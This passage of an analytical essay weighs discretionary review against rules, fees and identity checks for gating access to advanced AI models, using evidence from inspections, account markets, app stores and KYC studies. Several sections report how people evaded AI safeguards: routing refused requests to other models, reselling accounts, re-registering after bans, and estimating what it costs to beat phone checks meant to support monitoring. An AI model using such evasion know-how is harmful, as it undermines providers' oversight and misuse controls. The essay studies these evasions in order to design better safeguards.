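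The variety of applicants matters as well as their number. The table assumes that one set of criteria fits everyone. If the 50,000 applicants fell into 200 groups that each needed their own criteria, writing them all would cost $80 million, and reviewing each application separately would again be cheaper. Most bug hunters are much more alike than that, so a large tier for them can rely on rules. Operators of power grids and interbank payment networks have much less in common.

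The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes. In this example, a specialist's review costs $980 more than a clerk's check. If a false approval would lead to $10 million of harm, the review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a false approval by about 0.01 percentage points. If the harm would be $100,000, the review has to reduce that chance by about one percentage point, which is a lot to expect when most applicants are honest. High stakes therefore justify individual review for larger groups than the table suggests, provided that specialists make fewer mistakes than clerks.

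Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone works out the details, which weakens the common argument that discretion is better because rules are crude. A rule can have hundreds of exceptions, and a reviewer can be as crude as any rule, for instance by rejecting everyone from a university they haven't heard of. The advantage of a reviewer is that nobody has to decide in advance how to handle a situation that may never arise.

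Kaplow also sees an advantage in rules because people can more easily find out what they require and so are more likely to follow them. This is true of honest applicants, but clear rules are a drawback when an attacker is looking for a list of requirements to copy. This part of the case for discretion does not depend on cost.

### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

Good evidence on whether reviewers choose better than a fixed procedure comes from factories in western India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The regulator had too few staff to inspect plants as often as required, and its inspectors largely decided for themselves which ones to visit.

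*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes an experiment on 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and kept the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. An environmental engineer and a scientist carried out each visit. The inspectors had no say over which plants in the group received the extra visits.

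The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections. Plants that would have been slightly over the legal limit moved slightly under it, but total pollution hardly fell. The small effect was surprising because the plants already had equipment that worked when they switched it on, and the regulator could shut down a plant that polluted badly.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the regulator punished only the worst polluters, and that its inspectors already knew roughly which plants those were. The extra visits uncovered many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. Even daily visits would not have led to a penalty for an average plant, because its readings would never be high enough.

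Duflo and colleagues found that when inspectors chose which plants to visit, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They used the experiment to estimate the main quantities in a model of how plants respond to inspections, then simulated what would have happened if the regulator had chosen where to send the extra visits. In the simulation, those visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not test this directly, since no group of plants received extra visits of the inspectors' choosing.

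This is decent evidence that experienced officials know things a mechanical procedure ignores, but it applies to AI only with caution. The inspectors' choices in Gujarat were compared with random selection, and published criteria are much better than random selection. A rule that sent inspectors back to any plant whose last reading was very high might have done nearly as well as the inspectors.

The inspectors also could choose only which plants to inspect. The legal limit was the same for every plant, and instruments measured whether a plant exceeded it. A reviewer who refuses an application decides the outcome and has no such measurement to check the decision against. The Gujarat result is therefore stronger evidence for letting reviewers choose which applications to investigate and which accounts to audit than for letting them choose whom to admit.

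Inspectors also get better feedback than people who review requests for AI access. An inspector who suspects a plant finds out the same day whether the suspicion was right. A reviewer who refuses a virologist never learns what the virologist would have done, and one who approves an attacker may not find out for months, if ever. Duflo and colleagues stress that even the inspectors' information was poor, because the regulator judged a whole year of pollution from a couple of half-hour visits.

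A provider could run a version of the experiment by auditing a random sample of approved accounts alongside the accounts its reviewers found suspicious, then comparing the rates of misuse. If the rates were similar, the reviewers' suspicions would be little help in finding misuse. Reading a random 1% of requests, as Redwood Research has proposed, would provide much of the data.

### Five biology cases

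In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of researchers who had used Claude for biology with possible weapons applications. These cases are the hardest test so far of whether experts can recognise a dangerous user. Three concerned viruses and two venoms and toxins. All five had legitimate explanations, such as preparing for a pandemic or developing painkillers. Anthropic said that the researchers were working scientists and that it did not assert that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names and countries.

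None of them had applied for special access. In each case someone had got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, either directly or through a reseller. The cases still show how much a skilled team can learn about a user's purpose, though the team had far more information than an application form would provide.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid their requests by using a service that keeps no records, and it later sent other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. An investigator found the platform by following up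 an odd detail, which is how case-by-case judgement is supposed to work, and no list of blocked words would have led Anthropic to it.

The other cases were less clear. One researcher, who worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let through most of the work in the two toxin cases, as intended. One of the researchers in those cases told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain materials vague in progress reports, which could mean the researcher was hiding a weapons project or protecting unpublished results.

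Anthropic could not tell which of these projects were legitimate, and it banned the accounts. The New York Times reporter Dustin Volz says in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company erred on the side of caution because missing a real weapons effort could be so serious. In the two toxin cases, though, the stated reason for the ban was that the researchers had used Claude from a region where Anthropic does not allow it. Anthropic could not have used that fixed rule to decide the cases if the same scientists had been doing the same work in a permitted country.

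### What experts could not tell

Outside experts also disagreed about the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. But Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The viruses and other pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

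Even the evasion has more than one possible explanation. Koblentz told Gounder it might reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or just scientists' wish to use the best tools available. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the help their American and European colleagues already had.

If a company had asked Weber and Koblentz to review these five as applicants, it might have received different answers, partly because context was missing. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A provider can ask applicants for nearly all of this, whereas Anthropic's investigators had to piece it together from messages and account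 data. Formal review should therefore do better than Anthropic did here, except on evidence about a country's weapons programme, which governments are more likely to have than AI companies.

Even the applicant may not know some of what a reviewer needs to find out. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the overall aim. Such a scientist would answer every question honestly, have real publications and pass any interview, so a reviewer would have to examine the institution to find the danger.

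Very high stakes create a further problem. Suppose that giving a scientist access is worth $100,000 to medicine, and that misuse would cost $10 billion. By the earlier inequality, approval makes sense only if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 100,000. No expert can tell from a research plan whether the chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. A cautious reviewer will therefore refuse any applicant who raises a doubt, which in practice may work like a blanket rule against unfamiliar institutions. Judgement is most useful when the stakes are high enough to justify the expense of a review but low enough that the reviewer can approve someone despite some doubt.

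### Review that continues after approval

Supporters of case-by-case approval can reply that the first decision need not be perfect, because reviewers can keep monitoring use after approval. All five cases were found through monitoring. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Reviewers can also use the record of activity after approval to correct their own mistakes.

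The cases also show that correction can come late. An hour was enough to draft a complete grant application. The bird flu researcher had weeks of help, but this did limited damage because the classifiers had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks. The five cases are also only ones that Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

The bans also did not last. The operator of the platform in the first case returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Continuing review depends on identity checks that keep banned users out, which were missing here. It also depends on stored records, which the platform's customers avoided by using services that kept none.

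Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. It wants these programmes to combine evidence about the account and the institution with enough stored data to detect misuse. This suggests an option between approval and refusal for uncertain cases. The reviewer can grant a weaker model or narrower permissions, require the applicant to agree to data storage, and review the case again after a few weeks of use. A patient attacker could behave well for those weeks, but would have only limited access during that time.

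## How hard each gate is to get round: evidence from online platforms

Some people will get round any gate, as the resellers in Anthropic's biology cases did within days of a ban, so a gate should be judged by how much getting round it costs. For online platforms, researchers can measure this cost from the prices criminals openly charge for accounts that have already passed the platforms' checks.

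Suppose a pass costs $c$, a share $r$ of the passes on sale actually work, and the buyer expects to gain $g$ from each working one before the platform bans it. Buying is worthwhile when

$$g > \frac{c}{r}.$$

A check that raises the price of a working account to $1 stops only people who would have made less than $1 from it. It deters a spammer who earns 50 cents per account but has little effect on a fraudster who earns $200. In Friedman and Resnick's theory, cheats stop coming back once a new name costs more than they earn by cheating. Prices in account markets show what a new name costs in practice.

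The price of fake accounts is an imperfect measure of a gate's strength. It also rises when more people want fake accounts, even if the checks are no better. If few people try to pass a gate, there may be no market price at all, even if the gate is weak.

### Twitter accounts at four cents each

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They paid a little over $5,000 for 121,027 accounts, according to Krebs on Security (2013). The median price was 4 cents per account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day. They rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents.

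Twitter's checks at the time were weak, but the team could estimate how much some of them added to the price of an account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one, an increase of 56% but less than 2 cents an account. When Twitter gave sellers a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, they failed 92% of the time and kept trying.

Phone checks seemed to make more difference. Sellers offered Facebook accounts with a verified phone number for 45 cents to $1.50, compared with 10 cents for accounts without one. Thomas and colleagues only had permission to buy Twitter accounts, so they couldn't test whether the Facebook offers were genuine.

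The researchers then trained software to recognise the sellers' accounts from how they were registered, and Twitter suspended several million of them. Of the 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended on delivery. Of the 6,879 they bought two weeks later, 54% were.

Sellers barely changed their list prices, but the price of a working account rose sharply. Accounts were listed at 4 cents each and only one in ten worked, so a working account cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later it cost about 9 cents, still twice the usual price. Some sellers promised to replace dead accounts, so they may have borne part of the cost. The suspensions also did little harm to honest users. The team estimated that only about 6 in 100,000 suspended accounts were legitimate.

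A lasting tenfold price increase might have ruined the spammers, but it is hard to be sure. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the 27 sellers earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, while the spam and fake-antivirus businesses that such accounts can serve had revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Customers like these could probably have paid several times as much for accounts and still made a profit.

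### What it costs to beat a phone check

Most online platforms now require a phone number, so sellers offer fake phone verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in December 2025, which tracks the daily prices and stocks of these verifications for more than 500 platforms. Its researchers found 17 sellers and base the index on a handful of the larger ones, according to the index's *Methodology*.

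These are average prices for one fake verification in the year to July 2025:

| Averaged across | Price |
|---|---|
| All platforms, Japan | $4.93 |
| All platforms, Australia | $3.24 |
| All platforms, United States | $0.26 |
| All platforms, United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| All platforms, Russia | $0.08 |
| All countries, WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| All countries, Telegram | $0.89 |
| All countries, Amazon | $0.12 |
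| All countries, X | $0.10 |
| All countries, Meta | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A Japanese verification costs almost 20 times as much as an American one, which suggests that an identity check can make a real difference even when the platform doesn't carry it out. But the figures don't separate the effect of the ID rules from the effect of SIM card prices.

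A buyer can often avoid using phone numbers from expensive countries. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and most readers will not notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number, so anyone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but they found no such pattern for Facebook or Instagram. The need for local numbers may explain the increases.

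The same problem would arise if an AI provider accepted identity documents from every country on equal terms. Its check would be about as easy to get round as the easiest document is to fake or borrow. Refusing documents from countries with weak identity systems would make it more expensive to pass the check fraudulently, but it would also shut out every honest applicant who has no other document.

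Purchased verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, or real SIM cards, which look like those of ordinary customers. At 26 cents an attempt and a 21% success rate, a working verification would cost about $1.24 if the seller gave no refunds for failures.

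Phone checks have not become more expensive to beat since 2013. That year, sellers advertised verifications at 10 to 15 cents each in bulk, or 25 cents for smaller orders, and the 2025 average for Meta's platforms was lower. Laws have so far shifted the trade more than stopped it. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended sales of Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain outlawed SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce the verifications, but the law had not yet taken effect when the Cambridge study was published.

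The index covers OpenAI, among other services. At these prices, requiring a phone number does little to stop an attacker from avoiding a fee or a ban by opening another account. In the earlier example of an escalating price, an attacker would stay with one account only if a second cost more than $961. If a phone check were the only identity check behind Redwood's monitoring, an attacker could spend less than $50, even at Japanese prices, on the ten identities needed for a 97% chance of finishing 100 requests.

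### X replaces review with payment

Until November 2022, Twitter (now X) gave blue check marks to celebrities, journalists and other prominent people after its staff reviewed who they were. This judgement gate also failed at times, and in 2021 Twitter admitted that it had mistakenly verified a small number of fake accounts.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave its blue verification mark to anyone who paid for a subscription, according to Scottish Legal News' *X fined €120 million for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*. The subscription cost $8 a month. Within days, someone used a verified account to impersonate the drug company Eli Lilly and announce that insulin was free. The real company had to apologise for the confusion. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got the mark for a fake account in the name of Senator Ed Markey, who had agreed to the test.

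Twitter stopped taking subscriptions and brought them back in December, this time requiring a confirmed phone number and promising to review accounts before they received the mark. Based on the Cambridge figures, the phone requirement would have added about 10 cents to the cost of an impersonation, so any further deterrent had to come from the review.

An $8 fee can deter someone who wants thousands of marked accounts to sell cheap goods. The Eli Lilly impostor needed only one account, and apparently wanted to make a point about insulin prices rather than make money. No fee that ordinary subscribers would pay could have reliably stopped that person, but a reviewer who asked for proof of employment at Eli Lilly probably would have.

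Twitter had made a false verification mark cheaper to get, but the mark kept much of its value because people still trusted it. Xiao and colleagues (2023), at Princeton University, surveyed 299 Americans chosen to resemble the population. More than half misunderstood what Twitter required for verification, and over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey marks for organisations and governments. Readers who think staff have checked an account are easier to deceive.

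The Princeton team also compared the verification status of 2.85 million accounts just before the change with their status in January 2023. Accounts that posted conservative political content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were especially likely to have gained a blue mark. The fee therefore changed who got in, but it selected for traits that have little to do with whether people are who they say they are. The comparison does not show how many of the new subscribers were impostors.

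On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its paid blue checkmark. The Commission found that the checkmark deceives users and exposes them to scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It did not object to the fee. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to falsely claim that they have.

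In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations (AFP, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X is still challenging the fine at the EU's General Court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

Twitter laid off about half its staff a few days before it began selling the mark. The layoffs may help explain why it handled the impersonations badly, and nobody knows how the old system would have coped with so few people. But the impostors got their marks by paying for them, which the layoffs do not explain.

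### Steam's staff, votes and $100 fee

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, moved in stages from case-by-case approval to a fee. At first, staff at Valve, which runs Steam, chose which games to sell. In August 2012 Valve introduced Greenlight, which let users vote for the games they wanted. People immediately submitted joke and fake entries, so within about a week Valve began charging each developer a one-time fee of $100, which it gave to charity.

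Developers soon learned to trade free copies of games for votes. Some also abused trading cards, virtual collectibles that users earn by playing a game and can sell to each other. Valve explained in May 2017 that these developers were making fake games and giving thousands of copies to automated accounts, which "played" them and collected the cards. The developers could make money even if no real person bought the game.

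A higher entry fee would have stopped this only if it exceeded the income from the cards. Valve instead reduced the income by stopping a game from producing cards until there was enough evidence that real people were buying and playing it. In the notation above, Valve lowered $g$ and left $c$ unchanged, so honest developers paid nothing extra. Giving new AI users narrower permissions at first works in much the same way.

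In June 2017 Valve replaced voting with Steam Direct, which charges developers $100 for each game and refunds it once the game has earned $1,000. Valve had considered fees of up to $5,000 but chose a low one to keep the shop open to small developers. The refund depends on sales rather than good behaviour, so a developer whose misleading game sells well still gets the $100 back.

Steam released about 4,200 games in 2016, 7,700 in 2017 and 9,000 in 2018, according to Steam Spy, an independent tracking site. The fee did not hold numbers down. It may not have caused much of the increase either, because growth was already rapid under voting. Nearly 40% of the games on Steam at the end of 2016 had come out that year.

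Quality is harder to judge than volume, because more games of every kind got in and a buyer who never sees the bad ones loses little from them. The clearest evidence of abuse came in September 2017, when Valve removed 173 games by Silicon Echo Studios, many of them nearly identical. Valve said that one person was behind them, using several accounts. Some of the games dated from the Greenlight years, so the case is evidence against both systems. It also shows how little replacement accounts added to the cost per game under Greenlight, where a developer paid the $100 fee once and could then submit any number of games.

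Steam Direct also introduced identity and tax paperwork, which Valve compared to opening a bank account. In 2017, Valve therefore replaced votes and a one-off fee with a fee per game and an identity check, and the figures do not show the separate effects of the new fee and the identity check.

### Google adds an ID check to a $25 fee

Google has long charged developers a one-time fee of $25 to publish on Google Play, its official shop for Android apps, which was never much of an obstacle. In April 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that criminals could buy a developer account for $60 to $200, while tools for getting malicious code past Google's checks sold for $2,000 to $20,000. If these prices are a fair guide, Google's inspection of each app was at least ten times as big an obstacle as registering an account.

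Later in 2023, Google began requiring new developers to verify their identity. In August 2025 it announced that it would extend this requirement to developers who distribute Android apps outside Google Play. Enforcement was to begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027. A full account costs $25, but students and hobbyists can get a free one that limits how many devices can install their apps.

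Google's main evidence was that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps installed from the internet than in apps on Google Play. It also said the checks on Google Play had helped stop criminals who relied on anonymity.

The 50-fold difference is weak evidence for identity checks. Google Play also scans apps and removes harmful ones, and someone who distributes malware has good reason to avoid the store even without an ID requirement. A better test would compare the amount of malware on Google Play, or the price of a stolen or rented developer account, before and after the 2023 checks. If that price had risen from $200 to $2,000, for instance, the checks would have achieved something even if some criminals still got through.

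The strongest objections came from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps. In September 2025 it argued that the plan would end the project, because it cannot make the developers whose apps it distributes register with Google. It also noted that malware had repeatedly appeared on Google Play despite Google's controls. Its alternative is to publish the source code for anyone to inspect, which checks the app rather than the developer. Two months later, Google promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers after clear warnings. This answers part of the objection, but fraudsters could still talk victims through the warnings.

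The three cases are far from experiments, because each platform changed some combination of its fee, checks and staffing at once while demand for access was also changing. They can show that a particular gate failed to stop a particular kind of abuse, such as when an $8 fee did not stop someone from posing as a drug company, but not how much abuse a different gate would have allowed with the same staff and users. Platforms can also often undo this abuse by deleting an account or a game, whereas an AI provider cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen. A rate of false approvals that is acceptable for Steam might therefore be far too high for biology.

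### Resold access to AI models

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said these attacks cost little because attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

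Competition from open-weight models limits what resellers can charge, just as it limits providers' own fees. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and gained no new capability from their tools, so these attacks are not evidence that criminals have got into the restricted tiers.

The largest numbers come from companies in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. In September 2026, Anthropic described how several Chinese AI developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

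| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 in ten days | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days |

Even at the Japanese price of $4.93, phone verification for all 5,380 of Moonshot's accounts would have cost about $26,500, which is very little for a company that develops AI models. Each account made only about 56 of the requests in the table on average, so Moonshot could lose one without much disruption. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

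Classifiers seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the ban on Chinese users. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's newest public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the restricted models Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which is mildly encouraging for vetting. But distillation takes a great many requests, and a vetted organisation that sent millions of them would be easy to notice. A hacker who needs only a few hours with Mythos could use one borrowed or stolen account. Anthropic may also have missed some distillation attempts.

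For its public models, Anthropic requires an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. Most honest users therefore never have to show ID. But a reseller with thousands of accounts can abandon any that Anthropic questions and buy replacements. The check becomes expensive for resellers only if Anthropic questions accounts before they have earned back what they cost, or asks everyone for ID. Even then, sellers who already offer Claude accounts verified in other people's names would meet some of the demand.

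Some attackers get past these gates by stealing access from someone who already has it. In one group of extortion cases, Anthropic found that criminals had taken a victim's AI API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Charging the key's owner a fee or reviewing their application would not have kept the thief out. Practitioners interviewed for a report published by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, thought that verification checks and a second login step could greatly reduce the risk of account theft, though with some inconvenience. Keys used by software need a different remedy, such as the seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's security programme. Under that limit, the thief would have had one week at most, unless they could steal the new key as well.

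## How well identity checks work in finance

Banks are legally required to check their customers and have been doing so for much longer than online platforms. In the United States, the duty dates back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress extended it in the 1980s to fight the drug trade, and again after the attacks of September 2001 to find money going to terrorists (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). The main target is money laundering, which means making criminal earnings look legitimate.

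### The steps of KYC

Know your customer (KYC) checks start with identification. A person shows a passport or similar document. Companies are harder to identify because anyone can set up a shell company, which has no real business but can still hold a bank account, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The bank therefore has to find the beneficial owner, the person who actually controls the company. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) summarises the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body whose rules nearly every country has adopted. Under these standards, the bank should get proof that the company exists, its by-laws and its registered address. It should also get a verified copy of the owner's photo ID or have the owner visit in person.

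Next the bank asks what the customer will use the account for, so it knows what activity to expect. A bakery might say it takes small card payments and pays a flour supplier every month. If $200,000 then arrives from abroad, the bank can compare the transfer with that description.

Banks should give extra scrutiny to customers who look risky. Opening an account with a suitcase of cash is legal, for example, but the bank should ask where the money came from. FATF calls this the risk-based approach, and it requires judgement, so KYC involves more than checking identity.

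Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for payments that don't fit the customer's profile. Thomson Reuters points out that an alert is only a reason to look closer, since the payment may have a documented business explanation. Monitoring also depends on the initial identity check. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Deletes Ownership Data but Banks Keep the Risk* notes that unusual flows between companies are easier to interpret if the bank knows that the companies have the same owner.

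Finally, the bank reports to the authorities. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, a threshold that Congress has never raised for inflation. Criminals began splitting their deposits to stay below it, which Congress then banned. Banks also report activity they find suspicious. US institutions filed just over 60,000 of these reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap could not tell whether the increase came from more fraud, better detection, or banks reporting anything doubtful to protect themselves.

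### Emails to 3,773 sellers of companies

The proposals to copy KYC for biology tools assume that people will run the checks properly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested this assumption on firms that set up shell companies for customers. FATF's rules require someone to know who owns a shell company, and in practice only these firms can find out.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Every consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and in nearly all versions asked which identity documents the firm would need. The rest of the email varied at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement.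 In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to "pay a premium" for confidentiality.

To comply, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Across all versions, 48% of the replies asked for less than that, and 22% asked for no identity documents. The table covers the international sample, which includes only 63 American firms because the researchers ran a separate experiment on the other 1,722.

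| Version of the email | Emails | No ID needed | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
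| Premium | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The terrorism signal made firms less likely to offer a company without ID, but they did not ask for certified ID more often, as the rules intend them to. Instead, many did not reply. Most silence had nothing to do with risk, because 91% of the firms that had never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up question. But firms received the versions of the email at random, so the extra 13 percentage points of silence after the terrorism version must be mostly a reaction to it.

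The corruption signal made almost no difference to offers without ID. Firms also demanded certified ID less often from customers with this signal, which worried Findley and colleagues, but most of that fall came from firms not replying. Among those that replied, 33% asked for certified ID, compared with 34% in the low-risk version.

A criminal can keep emailing firms until one makes an offer without asking for ID. On average, a low-risk customer would have to email 11.5 firms, and the apparent terrorist 18.5. That would take perhaps an afternoon, so the check is still easy to get round, even though most firms either ask for ID or don't reply.

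Tax havens did much better than rich countries, despite their reputation. Getting an offer of a company without ID took an average of 25.2 emails in tax havens and 7.8 in rich countries. In eight of the countries and territories that received at least 25 emails, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm made such an offer. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect records in several countries that regulate these firms. The United States did not license or regulate them, and in the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no ID. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for a certified copy.

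Telling firms about the rule had no clear effect, and neither did mentioning penalties from FATF. But when emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces disclosure, offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. The firms were evidently more worried about an agency that could demand money from them than about an international body.

### Does money weaken an identity check?

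With the premium emails, the share of firms that asked for certified ID fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, a statistically significant drop. The report's summary calls the drop precipitous, and the text concludes that a significant proportion of firms can be bribed.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. The share of firms offering a company without ID fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, when it should have risen if the money had persuaded firms to drop the check. Chance could explain the fall, but a rough calculation from the counts puts the true change between a fall of 5.5 percentage points and a rise of 0.3, so a large increase is very unlikely. The largest increase, five points, was in firms that didn't reply. Some of the firms that would have asked an ordinary customer for certified ID may have found the offer suspicious and ignored it.

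Some firms did name a price. One offered to form a company anonymously for an extra $25. Another told the apparent terrorist that the stated purpose could be a front, then said nobody would do it for less than $5,000 a month. But a promise of money in a stranger's email is a much weaker temptation than a large customer who already pays every month. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a bribe from an unknown applicant rarely gets past the checks, but little evidence of how a company treats its best customers.

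### The second round, ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without ID rose from 8.7% of emails in the whole first round to 10%. Requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because the second search for firms was more thorough and the industry had changed. Still, it is hard to argue that checks had improved, even though many governments had tightened their laws in the meantime.

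One popular reform was a public register of company owners. Britain required owners to declare themselves on its register but did not require proof, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI provider that relied on registers like this would only be checking information that applicants had supplied themselves.

### Twelve companies and 5,000 banks

Banks might be expected to check identities better than company sellers do, because they have larger compliance departments and face much larger fines. For the follow-up, the researchers legally set up a dozen companies and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts, usually three times each. They didn't invent customers this time, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The risk varied with the country where the company was registered, such as Australia, the British Virgin Islands, Bangladesh or Pakistan, and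 with the wording of the email. In one version, the owner refused to disclose his identity.

Banks replied to 23% of the 15,563 emails. About 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless question beforehand, so the low reply rate is not a sign of caution.

The demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan each led banks to refuse more often and to make fewer offers, whether or not they required proper ID. The banks seem to have sorted customers into acceptable and unacceptable instead of checking the riskier ones more thoroughly. Most other signals made little difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected far larger effects. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that they had to identify the company's real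 owner, so an assistant's passport might have been enough.

The abstract of the final study, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for* *Banking Bad?*, describes the banks slightly more favorably, as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. The study also covers only first replies to an email, and a bank might ask more questions once it had a formal application. With those reservations, the bank study agrees with the earlier experiment that risky customers get little extra scrutiny.

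The two studies can't be compared on the effect of money, because the bank emails didn't offer to pay for breaking a rule. They stated a turnover of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. A larger turnover would mean more fees for the bank, but the amount stated made no significant difference.

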